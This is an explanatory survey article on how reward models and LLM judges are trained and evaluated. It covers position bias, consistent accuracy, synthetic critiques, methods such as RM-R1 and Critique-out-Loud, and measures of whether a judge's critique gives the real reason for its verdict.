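# Do reward models generalise across critique formats, tasks, languages and modalities?

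## What is a reward model, and what would it mean for one to generalise?

A reward model scores an AI system's answers. Developers use the scores to train that system or to choose among its answers. They need a reward model because most of what makes an answer good is hard to define. A computer can check whether a program passes its tests, but no rule can determine whether a letter of condolence is tactful. People can still compare two letters and pick the better one. Developers train a reward model on many such choices so that it can score any answer, including answers nobody has looked at.

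Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) brought reward models into wide use. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and train a reward model to predict them. In the last step, the language model, now called the policy, answers a large set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

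The best-known early case is InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues trained in this way in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They used about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt at a time. Each ranking yielded between six and 36 preference pairs, where a pair is a prompt with two answers, one of them labelled as better. The labels were noisy, since two contractors judging the same answers agreed about 73% of the time. This limits how well any model could predict a single person's choice.

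A reward model is also useful without further training of the policy. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N answers to one prompt and the user gets the one with the highest score. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a third use, filtering machine-written examples before they become training data.

### From preferences to scores

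The link between a preference and a score is usually the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If answer A has the score a and answer B the score b, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

If response A scores 2.0 and response B scores 1.0, the predicted preference for A is e² / (e² + e¹) ≈ 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) ≈ 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a three-point lead for A gives about 95%.

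Training uses the formula to learn scores from human choices. The reward model scores both answers in a preference pair, and training reduces the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the human choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person preferred A and 1.31 if the person preferred B. Over many pairs, training raises the scores of preferred answers relative to those of rejected ones.

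The formula uses only the difference between the scores, as Lambert points out. Scores of 11.0 and 10.0 would also give 73%, so a score of 2.0 means nothing by itself. Because the two answers in a pair always share a prompt, this training does not make scores comparable across prompts.

### Scalar reward models and judges

A scalar reward model outputs only a number, with no explanation. Developers usually build one by adding a small layer to an existing language model. The layer converts the model's internal state at the end of the answer into a score.

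A judge is a language model that evaluates answers by generating text. Its prompt contains instructions, the user's question and one or more answers. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the common two-answer case as a mapping from a question and two answers to an optional critique and a verdict. The critique is the written assessment, and the verdict is the final choice or score. When the verdicts serve as rewards, the judge is a generative reward model. Any capable language model can be prompted to act as a judge, but many developers train specialised ones, often on critiques written by a stronger model. In some hybrid designs, the model writes a critique and then a separate output layer produces a number.

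Scalar and generative reward models each judge better in some comparisons. Lambert finds that generative models tend to trail scalar ones on tests of reward models. Liu and colleagues reviewed direct comparisons on reasoning problems in which both kinds started from the same language model. The generative models typically did better, especially at picking the best of several solutions. Both findings can be true, since the second covers a narrower set of tasks and removes differences in the underlying model. Writing a critique also takes time, which matters when a training run needs millions of scores.

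Training on critiques makes it hard to know whether a judge will generalise. A judge trained on thousands of critiques may have learned what makes an answer better, but it may also have learned patterns common to those critiques, such as their headings, the faults they tend to mention and the sort of answer that tends to win.

### One answer, two answers, several answers

Judging tasks come in different formats. Suppose a user asks what year people first landed on the Moon and gets three answers. Answer A is "1969". Answer B is a friendly, bulleted passage about Neil Armstrong that gives the year as 1968. Answer C is "In the late 1960s".

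- **Pointwise:** the judge sees one answer at a time and scores it. On a scale of ten it might give A a 9, B a 2 and C a 5.
- **Pairwise:** the judge sees two answers side by side and picks one. Shown A and B, it should pick A.
- **Listwise:** the judge sees all three and ranks them: A, C, B.

A scalar reward model is pointwise by construction, and its scores can be used directly to choose or rank answers. A pairwise judge can rank many answers only through repeated comparisons, which may be inconsistent, since it could rate A above B, B above C and C above A. The evaluation format also includes the wording of the prompt and the required output, such as a letter, a number or a tie option.

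### Position bias and consistent accuracy

Reward models are usually measured by their accuracy on preference pairs, which is the share of pairs in which the model favours the answer labelled as better. This number can mislead for a pairwise judge, because the judge reads the answers in a particular order and may favour one for its place in the prompt. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported this position bias in every judge tested, and only GPT-4 gave the same result in both orders in more than 60% of cases.

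The order of the answers still affects the verdicts of later judges. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reversed the order of 1,120 answer pairs for three small or inexpensive models. Verdicts were inconsistent between the two orders in 76% of cases for Llama3-8B, 44% for Qwen3-4B and 25% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges on pairs of news summaries of nearly equal length, requiring them to choose one from each pair. Swapping the order of the summaries changed between 24% and 53% of the verdicts, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. The judges usually favoured the summary next to the source article, so the favoured position changed when the article came after the summaries instead of before them. The summaries in each pair were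 close to paraphrases of each other, and the rates would probably be lower where one answer is plainly better. Letting the judges declare a tie and having them assess each criterion before deciding cut the disagreement between orders by 44–65%.

Position bias also occurs when a judge ranks a whole list. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that asking for the ranking directly gave the highest accuracy of the listwise methods but also the most position bias.

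A common remedy for position bias, which *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) describes, is to run the judge twice with the answers swapped and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. *JudgeLM* (2023) argues that this doubles the computation and leaves the judge's bias unchanged, and instead adds swapped copies of each pair to the training data.

For measurement, the standard answer is consistent accuracy. Singh and colleagues count a pair as correct only if the judge identifies the better answer in both orders. The change shows most clearly in strategies that involve no judgement at all, tested on pairs that appear once in each order:

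| Strategy | Accuracy | Consistent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guess afresh each time | 50% | 25% |
| Always choose the first answer | 50% | 0% |
| Give each answer a fixed random score | 50% | 50% |

A judge that guesses at random has a 50% chance of being right in each order, so its consistent accuracy is 25%. A judge that always picks the first answer is right in exactly one of the two orders for every pair, so its consistent accuracy is 0%. The last row describes a scalar reward model with no skill. It scores each answer separately, so order cannot affect it and its ordinary and consistent accuracies are always equal. A consistent accuracy of 50% is therefore no better than chance for a scalar model but well above chance for a pairwise judge. A judge that is right in 75% of presentations can have a consistent accuracy anywhere between 50% and 75%.

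### RewardBench

Before 2024, developers mostly tested reward models on data left over from earlier RLHF projects, where disagreement among annotators capped accuracy at 60–70%. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin et al., 2024) introduced the first systematic benchmark for reward models. Its core set has 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer that people had verified. A pair counts as correct if the reward model scores the chosen answer higher, so random scoring would average 50%.

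The pairs fall into four sections. Chat has 358 fairly easy comparisons. Chat Hard has 456, and in many of them the rejected answer looks polished but responds to a slightly different request. Safety has 740, which test whether a model favours refusing dangerous requests and answering harmless ones that contain alarming words. Reasoning has 1,431, covering mathematics and code in six programming languages. In the code pairs, the correct and faulty programs may differ by one or two tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

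The gap between Chat and Chat Hard scores was an early sign that a good average can hide a weakness. Starling-RM-34B, one of the stronger models of the time, scored 96.9% on Chat and 57.2% on Chat Hard. The leading model, ArmoRM, scored 96.9% and 76.8%. These results are for 2024 models, and the field has since moved to harder tests such as RewardBench 2, on which models score about 20 points lower on average. The original RewardBench remains the reference point for much later work. Its prompts are in English and its answers are text, so it does not directly test how well a model judges answers in Hindi or pictures.

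### What can change between training and use

A reward model has to generalise even if its developers never intend to use it for anything new. As *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) explains, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows around 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, and the training data covers almost none of them. Even a light rewording produces an input that was not in the training data. Training the policy makes this harder, because the policy changes in response to the scores and drifts towards answers unlike those people compared, so the reward model must extrapolate beyond its data.

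Ouyang and colleagues ran an early test of one kind of generalisation. They divided their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups' choices and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% for people whose choices were in the training data and 69.6% for the others. That is a small loss, but the prompts and the kind of answer stayed the same, and over 96% of the data was English. Judges in use may meet much larger changes:

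| What shifts | Example |
|---|---|
| Evaluation format | The judge learned to choose between two answers and now has to score one |
| Critique style | It learned from long critiques with headings and now has to write, or read, two plain sentences |
| Questions | It meets new problems of a familiar kind |
| Models that wrote the answers | It learned on the answers of older, weaker models and now judges newer ones |
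| Task | It learned on mathematics and now judges summaries |
| Language | It learned in English and now judges answers in Swahili |
| Modality | It learned on text and now judges images, video or audio |

In practice, these shifts occur together. A benchmark in another language usually also has new questions and answers from other models, so a fall in accuracy could come from any of these changes. Singh and colleagues measure the effects of two of the shifts separately. They use the same questions for older and newer models to isolate the effect of newer answers. To isolate the effect of new questions, they keep the answering models fixed and compare questions the judge has never seen with questions from the training data that have been given fresh answers.

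Even a clean shift needs a point of comparison, because the new material may be harder. If a judge scores 80% on old answers and 70% on new ones, difficulty may explain some or all of the gap. Comparing two judges on the same new answers, one trained on old material and one on new, rules out that explanation. The same model before any judge training is another useful baseline, since it may already have judged well.

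### Telling judgement from form

A judge can score highly on new pairs from its training source without having learned to assess quality. If better answers in that source also tend to be longer, a judge that has learned only to favour length will do well on both the training and test pairs. Showing that it assesses quality requires pairs in which form and quality don't match, such as those where the better answer is shorter.

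One kind of test changes the form of a comparison but keeps its content. In the Moon example, a researcher could swap the order of the answers, strip the bullet points from answer B, or ask for scores instead of a choice. A judge that has learned to assess quality should still favour A. Some of these tests need no human labels. Zarei and colleagues observe that swapping two summaries cannot change which is better, so a judge that prefers a different summary after the swap is wrong at least once. But a consistent judge can still be wrong. One that always favours the longer answer would pick B in both orders.

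The opposite test keeps the form and changes the content. If the researcher corrects the year in B and puts the wrong one in A, leaving length and tone unchanged, the judge should now prefer B. A judge whose verdict stays the same in the first test and switches in the second is responding to the year.

When a judge writes critiques, the reasons it gives are also evidence. A judge that prefers A for being "clear and concise" and never mentions the date has reached the right verdict without finding the error, and its reason would not help it reject a concise answer with the wrong year. Training experiments can measure what critiques add by comparing a judge trained on full critiques with one trained on the same pairs with only the verdicts, then testing both on new formats, tasks or languages. A third judge, trained on critiques that keep their layout but not their reasoning, would show how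 much of the difference came from the layout.

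## How are judges trained on synthetic critiques?

Developers use synthetic critiques as text that a reward model reads before it scores an answer, or as text that a judge learns to write. In the simplest method, a separate model writes the critiques and the reward model only reads them. Other methods train the judge to write critiques itself, by imitation, reinforcement learning or both. Each of these methods has a stage where training can reward the form of a critique instead of the judgement in it.

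### Critiques as extra input

In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) used an existing language model to write a short critique of each answer in 5,000 human-labelled preference pairs. The language model received one answer at a time, without the label. Ye and colleagues then added each critique to the end of its answer and trained a scalar reward model on the combined text, using a version of the Bradley–Terry loss. They used the same language model to critique the test answers.

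The experiments covered six critique writers and three starting models. Good critiques helped the two starting models that had no earlier preference training. With critiques from GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest writer, accuracy on RewardBench's Reasoning section rose from 54.5% to 75.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 71.8% to 85.3% for a 35-billion-parameter model. The paper's text reports average gains of 16 and 14 points over the whole benchmark, but its section scores imply gains of 8 to 12 points, depending on how one weights the sections.

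Poor critiques, written by the small LLaMA2-7B-Chat, lowered the 7-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy from 54.5% to 43.1% on Reasoning and from 60.0% to 38.8% on Safety. Even good critiques did little for the third starting model, Command R, which had already been through preference training. GPT-4 Turbo's critiques raised its Chat Hard score from 73.9% to 82.5% but slightly lowered its scores on the other three sections. On PandaLM, a separate set of 762 human-labelled prompts, critiques from each of the six writers lowered Command R's score by 9 to 12 points.

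The main attraction of synthetic critiques is that they reduce the need for human labelling. A reward model trained on 5,000 pairs with critiques from the language model Command R+ did about as well on RewardBench as one trained on 90,000 plain pairs. With GPT-4 Turbo's critiques, 5,000 pairs beat 200,000 plain ones, which is the basis for the paper's estimate that one good critique is worth about 40 plain pairs. The advantage shrinks as data grows, and at 200,000 pairs, reward models trained with and without Command R+'s critiques performed about equally.

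Ye and colleagues also tested whether Command R+'s critiques only convey its overall opinion of the answers. They asked it to score the answers directly, from 0 to 10. It scored the better answer higher in only 6.7% of Reasoning pairs, or 36.9% if it wrote a critique first. With its critiques, the two reward models without earlier preference training reached 69.9% and 81.4%. The comparison favours the reward models, because a tie counted as an error and whole-number scores often tie. Still, a gap this wide suggests that the reward models used more from the critiques than Command R+'s overall opinion.

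It is less clear what the reward models used in the critiques. A reward model could rely on a critique's content, such as a remark that the year is wrong, or on the writer's habits, such as opening with praise when an answer is good. Each reward model was trained and tested on critiques by the same writer, so either strategy would raise its accuracy. Testing it on another writer's critiques would help show which strategy it used.

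### Models that write their own critiques

Calling a second model for every score is expensive. Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, built a hybrid that writes the critique itself and then scores the answer with the critique in view. Training has three steps:

1. A much larger teacher, Llama 3.1 405B, critiques every answer in the training pairs, and the model learns to reproduce those critiques.
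2. The model writes its own critiques of the same answers, and these replace the teacher's in the training data.
3. The model learns to score answers while reading its own critiques. It also continues to train on the critique text, so that it does not lose the ability to write.

The loss in the last step is L = L_score + λ · L_critique, where L_score is the Bradley–Terry loss, L_critique is the negative log-probability of the critique text, and λ is the weight on L_critique.

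Critiques raised average accuracy on RewardBench by 4.65 percentage points for an 8-billion-parameter model and 5.84 for a 70-billion-parameter one, compared with ordinary scalar reward models. Ankner and colleagues also used the models to pick the best of 16 answers. Against a fixed opponent, these picks won more often than the scalar models' picks, by 1.84 percentage points for the smaller model and 0.89 for the larger. Llama 3.1 405B judged the answers, but it had also labelled the training pairs and written the teacher critiques, so the win rates partly measure agreement with the teacher.

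The second step replaces the teacher's critiques with the small model's own, which are worse, so that the scoring layer is trained on the kind of critiques it will see in use. Suppose the teacher catches nearly every wrong date. A scoring layer trained on the teacher's critiques learns that when a critique reports no factual errors, the facts are right. The small model misses more errors, so the scoring layer would rely too much on the absence of reported errors in its critiques. The two models also phrase things differently, so a phrase that reliably marked a bad answer in the teacher's critiques may never appear in the small model's.

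Ankner and colleagues measured the effect of the mismatch by training a version on the teacher's critiques throughout. Average accuracy on RewardBench fell by 5.60 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 3.03 for the 70-billion one, which left the smaller model about a point worse than a reward model that reads no critiques. In the best-of-16 test, losses of 3.31 and 1.56 points left both sizes worse than a model without critiques. The scoring layer had evidently become tied to the kind of critique it trained on, although the experiment can't separate the effect of the critiques' reliability from that of their wording. Training on the model's own critiques may not fully fix the mismatch, because the model writes them for answers whose teacher critiques it has just studied, and it probably does worse on new answers.

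*Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Critic-RM, a method that needs only the model itself and human preference labels. This makes it useful to developers whose model is already among the strongest and who have no better model to learn from. The model writes several critiques of each answer, each with a score from 1 to 10, and a pair of answers stays in the training set only if the preferred answer has the higher average score. The model then either summarises the critiques or grades them and keeps the best. Training starts with critique writing alone and moves towards scoring in the final pass through the data. Yu and colleagues chose this order because critique writing benefits from repetition, while scoring overfits when the model sees the same pairs too often. They report accuracy 3.7–7.3% higher than standard reward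 models and prompted judges.

Because the filter compares averages, a bad critique can pass it. If the preferred answer gets scores of 9, 8 and 3 and the rejected one gets 6, 6 and 5, the averages are 6.7 and 5.7. The filter keeps the pair, including the critique that gave the preferred answer a 3. The grading step may remove that critique, but the grader is the same model and has the same weaknesses. The scoring loss doesn't penalise the bad critique either, since it depends only on which answer gets the higher score. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the critiques in both Critique-out-Loud and Critic-RM as mainly a by-product of the reward.

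A later comparison was much less favourable to self-written critiques. In *RM-Distiller*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) retrained several methods on the same data, starting from a 3-billion-parameter model and using GPT-4o as the teacher. A plain reward model averaged 70.3% on RewardBench, Ye and colleagues' method 75.4%, and Critique-out-Loud 64.2%. Ye and colleagues' method read GPT-4o's critiques at test time, whereas Critique-out-Loud relied on critiques written by the very small model itself. Zhou and colleagues' description of their version of Critique-out-Loud also doesn't mention the step in which the model's own critiques replace the teacher's. If they skipped that step, the model learned to score responses using GPT-4o's critiques but was tested using its own, which could explain much of the shortfall.

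### Imitating a teacher's critiques

A judge that gives its verdict in text needs no scoring layer. The usual way to train one is supervised fine-tuning. A teacher writes a critique and a verdict for each pair, and the judge learns to reproduce them. The loss is the negative log-probability that the judge assigns to each next token in the teacher's text, summed over all the tokens.

The form of a critique influences a judge most directly when the judge is trained on synthetic critiques. If a critique has 200 tokens and the verdict is a single letter, the verdict contributes one of the 201 terms in the loss. The judge can reduce the loss considerably by learning the teacher's layout and frequent phrases before it gets any better at choosing between answers.

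Developers usually filter the teacher's critiques by discarding those that reach the wrong verdict on pairs whose labels they trust. This removes many bad critiques, but a teacher that guesses between two answers will be right half the time. If it finds the real difference in 60 of 100 pairs and guesses in the other 40, about 20 guesses will be right. About 80 critiques then pass the filter, and a quarter of them give reasons unrelated to the correct choice. These are cases of spurious correctness, and the judge learns to imitate them along with the rest. Filtering also removes the pairs the teacher found hardest, which leaves the judge with an easier training set.

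Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) had failed critiques rewritten so that the training data for their judge, RM-R1, would keep the hard pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the first versions, and about 25% of them reached the wrong verdict, mostly on difficult chat questions. The researchers then gave OpenAI's o3 each faulty critique with the right verdict and asked for a corrected version. Because o3 already had the verdict, it may have written a plausible case for it instead of finding the real flaw in the losing answer.

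Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also uses the failed critiques, as examples of what to avoid. The developer pairs two critiques of the same two answers, one with the right verdict and one with the wrong verdict. Training makes the judge more likely to produce the first, relative to the second, than it was before. Critiques differ in more than their verdicts, so if the successful ones tend to be longer or sound more certain, DPO will also teach the judge to write longer or more confident critiques.

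None of these methods changes the answers, which can also contain shortcuts. Zhou and colleagues address those in RM-Distiller, which trains a scalar reward model. The teacher explains what is wrong with a rejected answer and then corrects it with as few edits as possible. In one example, the rejected answer says that L[0] gives the last element of a list in Python, and the corrected one is identical except that it says L[-1], so a reward model can't use length or tone to choose between them.

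RM-Bench tests whether reward models can detect subtle errors and resist the influence of style. Adding the edited pairs raised accuracy on its hardest part from 19.0% to 34.6%, but lowered accuracy on its easiest part from 90.9% to 79.8%. Both changes would be expected if the reward model had relied on style and now did so less. Accuracy on the hardest part was still well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the model still relied on style to some extent.

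### Reinforcement learning on the verdict

Reinforcement learning trains the judge without example critiques to imitate. The judge writes several critiques of the same pair of responses, each ending in a verdict, and a program compares the verdicts with the label. Training then makes critiques with correct verdicts more likely. In RM-R1, the reward is +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. This reward is verdict-only, since the content of the critique doesn't affect it. RM-R1 also applies a small penalty if the judge moves too far from the starting model.

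RM-R1 uses an algorithm called group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which grades each judgement against the others in its group. A judgement's advantage is

advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

A positive advantage makes every token of that judgement more likely in future, and a negative one makes every token less likely.

Suppose the judge writes eight judgements on the earlier Moon question, comparing the answer "1969" with the friendly passage that says 1968. Five correctly choose "1969", but only two of those five point out that the passage gives the wrong year. The other three choose "1969" because it is clear and concise.

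The rewards are five +1s and three −1s, so the mean is 2/8 = 0.25. The right verdicts lie 0.75 above the mean and the wrong ones 1.25 below it. The standard deviation is √((5 × 0.75² + 3 × 1.25²) / 8) ≈ 0.97. Dividing by it gives the advantages:

| Judgements | Verdict | Critique | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Right | Points out the wrong year | +1 | +0.77 |
| 3 | Right | Praises clarity and brevity | +1 | +0.77 |
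| 3 | Wrong | Any | −1 | −1.29 |

All five successful judgements get the same advantage, but three are unsound. Most of the reinforcement in this group therefore goes to judgements that praise brevity. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) calls such rewards "noised" and explains that developers accept them because checking the steps of a critique is hard.

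If all eight verdicts are right, every reward equals the mean and all the advantages are zero, so the judge learns nothing from the group, even if only one critique is sound. If only one verdict is right, its advantage is about +2.65, more than three times as large as in the example, so training strongly reinforces a lucky guess on a hard pair.

A verdict-only reward can still favour sound reasoning. Suppose sound critiques lead to the right verdict 95% of the time and unsound ones 55% of the time. Over thousands of pairs, the sound critiques receive positive advantages more often and should become more common. But this effect depends on the training pairs. If the better answer is nearly always the longer one, a critique that praises detail receives almost as much reward as one that finds the actual error.

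Chen and colleagues found a flaw in Skywork Reward Preference, a widely used collection of 80,000 preference pairs. In about 30% of the pairs, mostly mathematics and code, every rejected answer contained a stray formatting marker that no preferred answer had. A judge could have earned a perfect reward on those pairs by looking for the marker, so the team removed them before training RM-R1.

### Rewards for the output format

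A program can check a judge's verdict only if it can find it in the output, so many developers also reward the judge for following a required layout. In *JudgeLRM*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) used such a reward to train judges that score two answers from 1 to 10. The judge earned 1 point for a correct layout and lost 1 for a badly broken one. It earned 2 points for ranking the two answers correctly and lost 1.5 for ranking them wrongly, with smaller bonuses for scores close to the reference. A correctly laid out judgement therefore received −0.5 in total if the ranking was wrong and at least 3 if it was right.

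A format reward mostly matters early in training. Once all the judgements in a group have the right layout, each gets the same bonus. This changes neither the rewards' distances from their mean nor their standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same. Consistent with this, adding a format reward made no significant difference to RM-R1, which had already learned the layout from its teachers' critiques.

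Other rewards for form do not cancel out in this way. One version of JudgeLRM received a bonus of 0.2 for reasoning longer than 120 tokens. On PandaLM, its verdicts agreed with the human labels exactly as often as without the bonus, but its F1 score, which averages performance over the possible verdicts, fell from 75.1 to 71.3.

### Combining imitation and reinforcement learning

JudgeLRM also compares supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning fairly directly, because both started from the same models and used the same training set. On test questions from the same source as the training data, the two methods were less than two points apart in agreement with the labels. On PandaLM, which has different questions and labels written by people rather than GPT-4, reinforcement learning led by 78.3% to 73.6% for the 7-billion-parameter judge and by 77.7% to 70.6% for the 3-billion one.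 The advantage was largest where the test differed most from the training data, as one would expect if supervised fine-tuning had taught the judges more about the source of that data.

RM-R1 combines imitation with reinforcement learning. It argues that imitation alone makes a judge overfit to patterns in the teacher's critiques, while reinforcement learning alone doesn't bring out the judge's full reasoning ability. The judge first learns from about 8,700 teacher critiques, then trains on 64,000 pairs with the verdict-only reward. Its instructions ask it to classify each question as chat or reasoning. For a chat question, it writes weighted criteria before comparing the answers, and for a reasoning question, it first solves the problem itself.

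The ablation below compares ways of training the same 32-billion-parameter model. RMB is a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness in 49 kinds of everyday use.

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only, about 9,000 pairs | 88.8 | 74.8 | 66.9 | 76.6 |
| Teacher critiques, about 9,000 pairs | 89.0 | 76.3 | 72.0 | 79.2 |
| Verdicts only, all pairs | 90.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 | 77.4 |
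| Teacher critiques, then verdicts only, all pairs | 91.2 | 76.7 | 65.4 | 77.8 |
| Teacher critiques, then reinforcement learning (RM-R1) | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 81.2 |

With the same 9,000 pairs, learning from critiques beat learning from verdicts by 2.6 points, but nearly all of that gain came from RMB and RM-Bench, so it would have been missed on RewardBench alone. After the judge had learned from critiques, supervised fine-tuning on bare verdicts lowered its average from 79.2% to 77.8% (fourth row), even though this added far more data. Reinforcement learning on the verdicts instead raised the average to 81.2%. The judge seems to benefit from continuing to write out its reasoning during further training.

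The table does not prove that imitation causes overfitting, because the ablation includes no judge trained on teacher critiques for all the pairs. Some of RM-R1's lead over the judge in the second row could come from training on more pairs.

Imitation contributed less in a second ablation, which used only RewardBench. The untrained model scored 85.8%. Reinforcement learning alone raised this to 89.5%, and adding the instructions about criteria and question types raised it to 90.8%. Training on teacher critiques before reinforcement learning added only another 0.6 points. It mainly brought the Chat score back up to 95.3%, after a drop from 95.8% to 92.3%. It also steadied training, which became unstable towards the end without it.

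Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. A judge trained by reinforcement learning alone chose the wrong answer and praised it for being clear and well organised. RM-R1 gave accuracy the most weight and chose the right answer, partly because the other one listed vision loss, which its critique described as untypical of the disease. But vision loss is a known complication of sickle-cell disease, which can damage the retina. RM-R1's critique reads much more like expert judgement than the first judge's, yet one of its main reasons is doubtful, and it would still have received the full reward if only the verdict were scored.

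## Is the written critique the real reason for the verdict?

A right verdict can come with a bad reason, like RM-R1's remark about vision loss. A critique can also mislead by giving a sound reason that had no influence on the verdict. Researchers test whether a judge's reasons are good by comparing its critique with the reasons people gave for the same preference. To test whether the reasons influenced the verdict, they have to change something, such as a label on an answer or the model's internal state, and see whether the verdict changes.

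Three 2026 studies compared critiques with human reasons, and all found that many correct verdicts come with critiques that miss what people cared about. The size of the problem depends heavily on how it is measured. There is less evidence on whether the critique influences the verdict, and most of it is indirect.

### Critiques written by people

Most preference collections contain only labels, so they can't show whether a judge's reasons are sound. HelpSteer3 also contains written critiques in which experts explain what they liked and disliked about each answer. Its pairs cover general conversation, code, science and several languages.

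Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reproduce one of these pairs in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. A user insists that "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. One answer suggests that the minister Geoffrey Howe may have called himself "mesmerized" by her, then discusses the difference between metaphors and literal claims. The other lists the offices Howe held and points out that no sources support the hypnosis story. Two of the three experts objected that nothing supports the "mesmerized" remark, and one of them also found the discussion of metaphors irrelevant. A researcher can check whether a judge that prefers the second answer identifies the same faults in the first.

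### Spurious correctness and the fidelity score

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) illustrates the problem with a user who froze during a presentation. One answer is sympathetic and gives its advice as a bulleted list. The other explains the role of the amygdala and tells the user to practise more. A judge picks the sympathetic answer because the bullets make it easy to scan. The verdict is right, but the judge would presumably also reward a cold answer with bullets.

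To count such cases, Lai and colleagues need a reference critique for every pair. A meta-judge reads the reference, picks out the differences that decided the preference and checks whether the judge's critique explicitly names them. A critique fails if it praises the tone when the reference points to a calculation error. It also fails if it only makes a vague remark, such as that one answer is more detailed. The results go into three measures:

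- accuracy = correct verdicts / all pairs
- spurious correctness = correct verdicts whose critique fails / correct verdicts
- fidelity score = correct verdicts whose critique passes / all pairs

The fidelity score is therefore accuracy × (1 − spurious correctness). On HelpSteer3, the general-purpose model Qwen3-14B has an accuracy of 74.1% and a spurious correctness of 40.0%. The product, 0.741 × 0.600 ≈ 0.445, matches its reported fidelity score of 44.5%. Out of 1,000 pairs, the model would get 741 right, but in about 296 of those its critique would miss the deciding reason.

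The table shows some of the HelpSteer3 results, in per cent. All of the judges are models from 2025.

| Judge | Accuracy | Spurious correctness | Fidelity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | 74.7 | 59.0 | 30.6 |
| RM-R1, 32B, from a DeepSeek-distilled model | 73.2 | 50.7 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 40.0 | 44.5 |
| RM-R1, 32B, from a Qwen model | 75.1 | 32.9 | 50.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 77.5 | 29.5 | 54.0 |
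| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 79.9 | 12.5 | 69.9 |
| GPT-5, thinking | 76.0 | 11.7 | 67.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1 | 5.6 | 73.7 |

The accuracies lie within seven points of each other, while spurious correctness ranges from under 6% to 59%. RRM-32B, a specialised judge trained by reinforcement learning on verdicts, is slightly more accurate than the smaller Qwen3-14B, which has no such training. But most of RRM-32B's correct verdicts come with a critique that misses the deciding reason. Specialised training doesn't always have this result, since the Qwen version of RM-R1 does better than Qwen3-14B on all three measures.

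Stronger general models mostly have lower rates. Lai and colleagues also conclude that judges give better reasons when they think at length before answering. With thinking turned on, GPT-5's rate falls from 20.5% to 11.7%, and the rates for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a small Qwen model also fall. But DeepSeek-V3.2's rate rises from 24.9% to 29.5%, and it rises on the other two benchmarks as well.

### Matching reasons one by one

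Spurious correctness treats each critique as a pass or a fail. Wang and colleagues instead measure how many of the experts' reasons a judge finds. They took 1,000 HelpSteer3 pairs, 250 from each of the four areas, and had GPT-5 split the experts' comments into separate points. GPT-5 kept specific faults, merged duplicates and dropped vague or conflicting remarks. The remaining pairs have three to seven points each, 4.4 on average.

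The judge lists its five most important reasons and then gives its verdict. Another model matches these reasons with the experts' points and scores each match from 0 to 1. Each reason can match only one point, which stops a judge from earning full marks with a single broad statement like "B follows the instructions better". The measure, called Rationale Consistency, is

Rationale Consistency = the average over all pairs of (total match score / number of expert points)

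Wang and colleagues show how it works with a request for adverts for a product called Tips. The adverts had to include the idea of playing a game in advance to relieve stress and stay within a "count limit" of 100. The experts preferred answer B and made four points:

| Experts' point | o3 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| A never names the product | Found | Missed |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit adverts | Missed | Missed |
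| A's adverts are longer than 100 characters | Found | Missed |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | Found | Missed |

OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose B, so an accuracy test would score them equally. But o3-mini preferred B for its emoji, its label on each option and a heading that describes the adverts as under 100 characters. It accepted that description without checking the adverts' length. On this pair, o3-mini scores 0 out of 4 and o3 scores 3 out of 4.

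The example fits a wider pattern. Across the 1,000 pairs, o3-mini was about as accurate as o3, but its Rationale Consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash was also close to Gemini 3 Pro in accuracy but much lower in Rationale Consistency. Even the best of the 19 models scored only around 0.4 on this measure.

That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how well people would do. Experts notice different things, so a second panel might also find only part of what the first listed. The ranking of the models is more informative than their absolute scores. The ranking changes little when a different model does the matching, as scores from Qwen3 Plus and DeepSeek-R1 are almost perfectly correlated (R² = 0.983). It also stays similar on 207 creative-writing pairs with points from different annotators.

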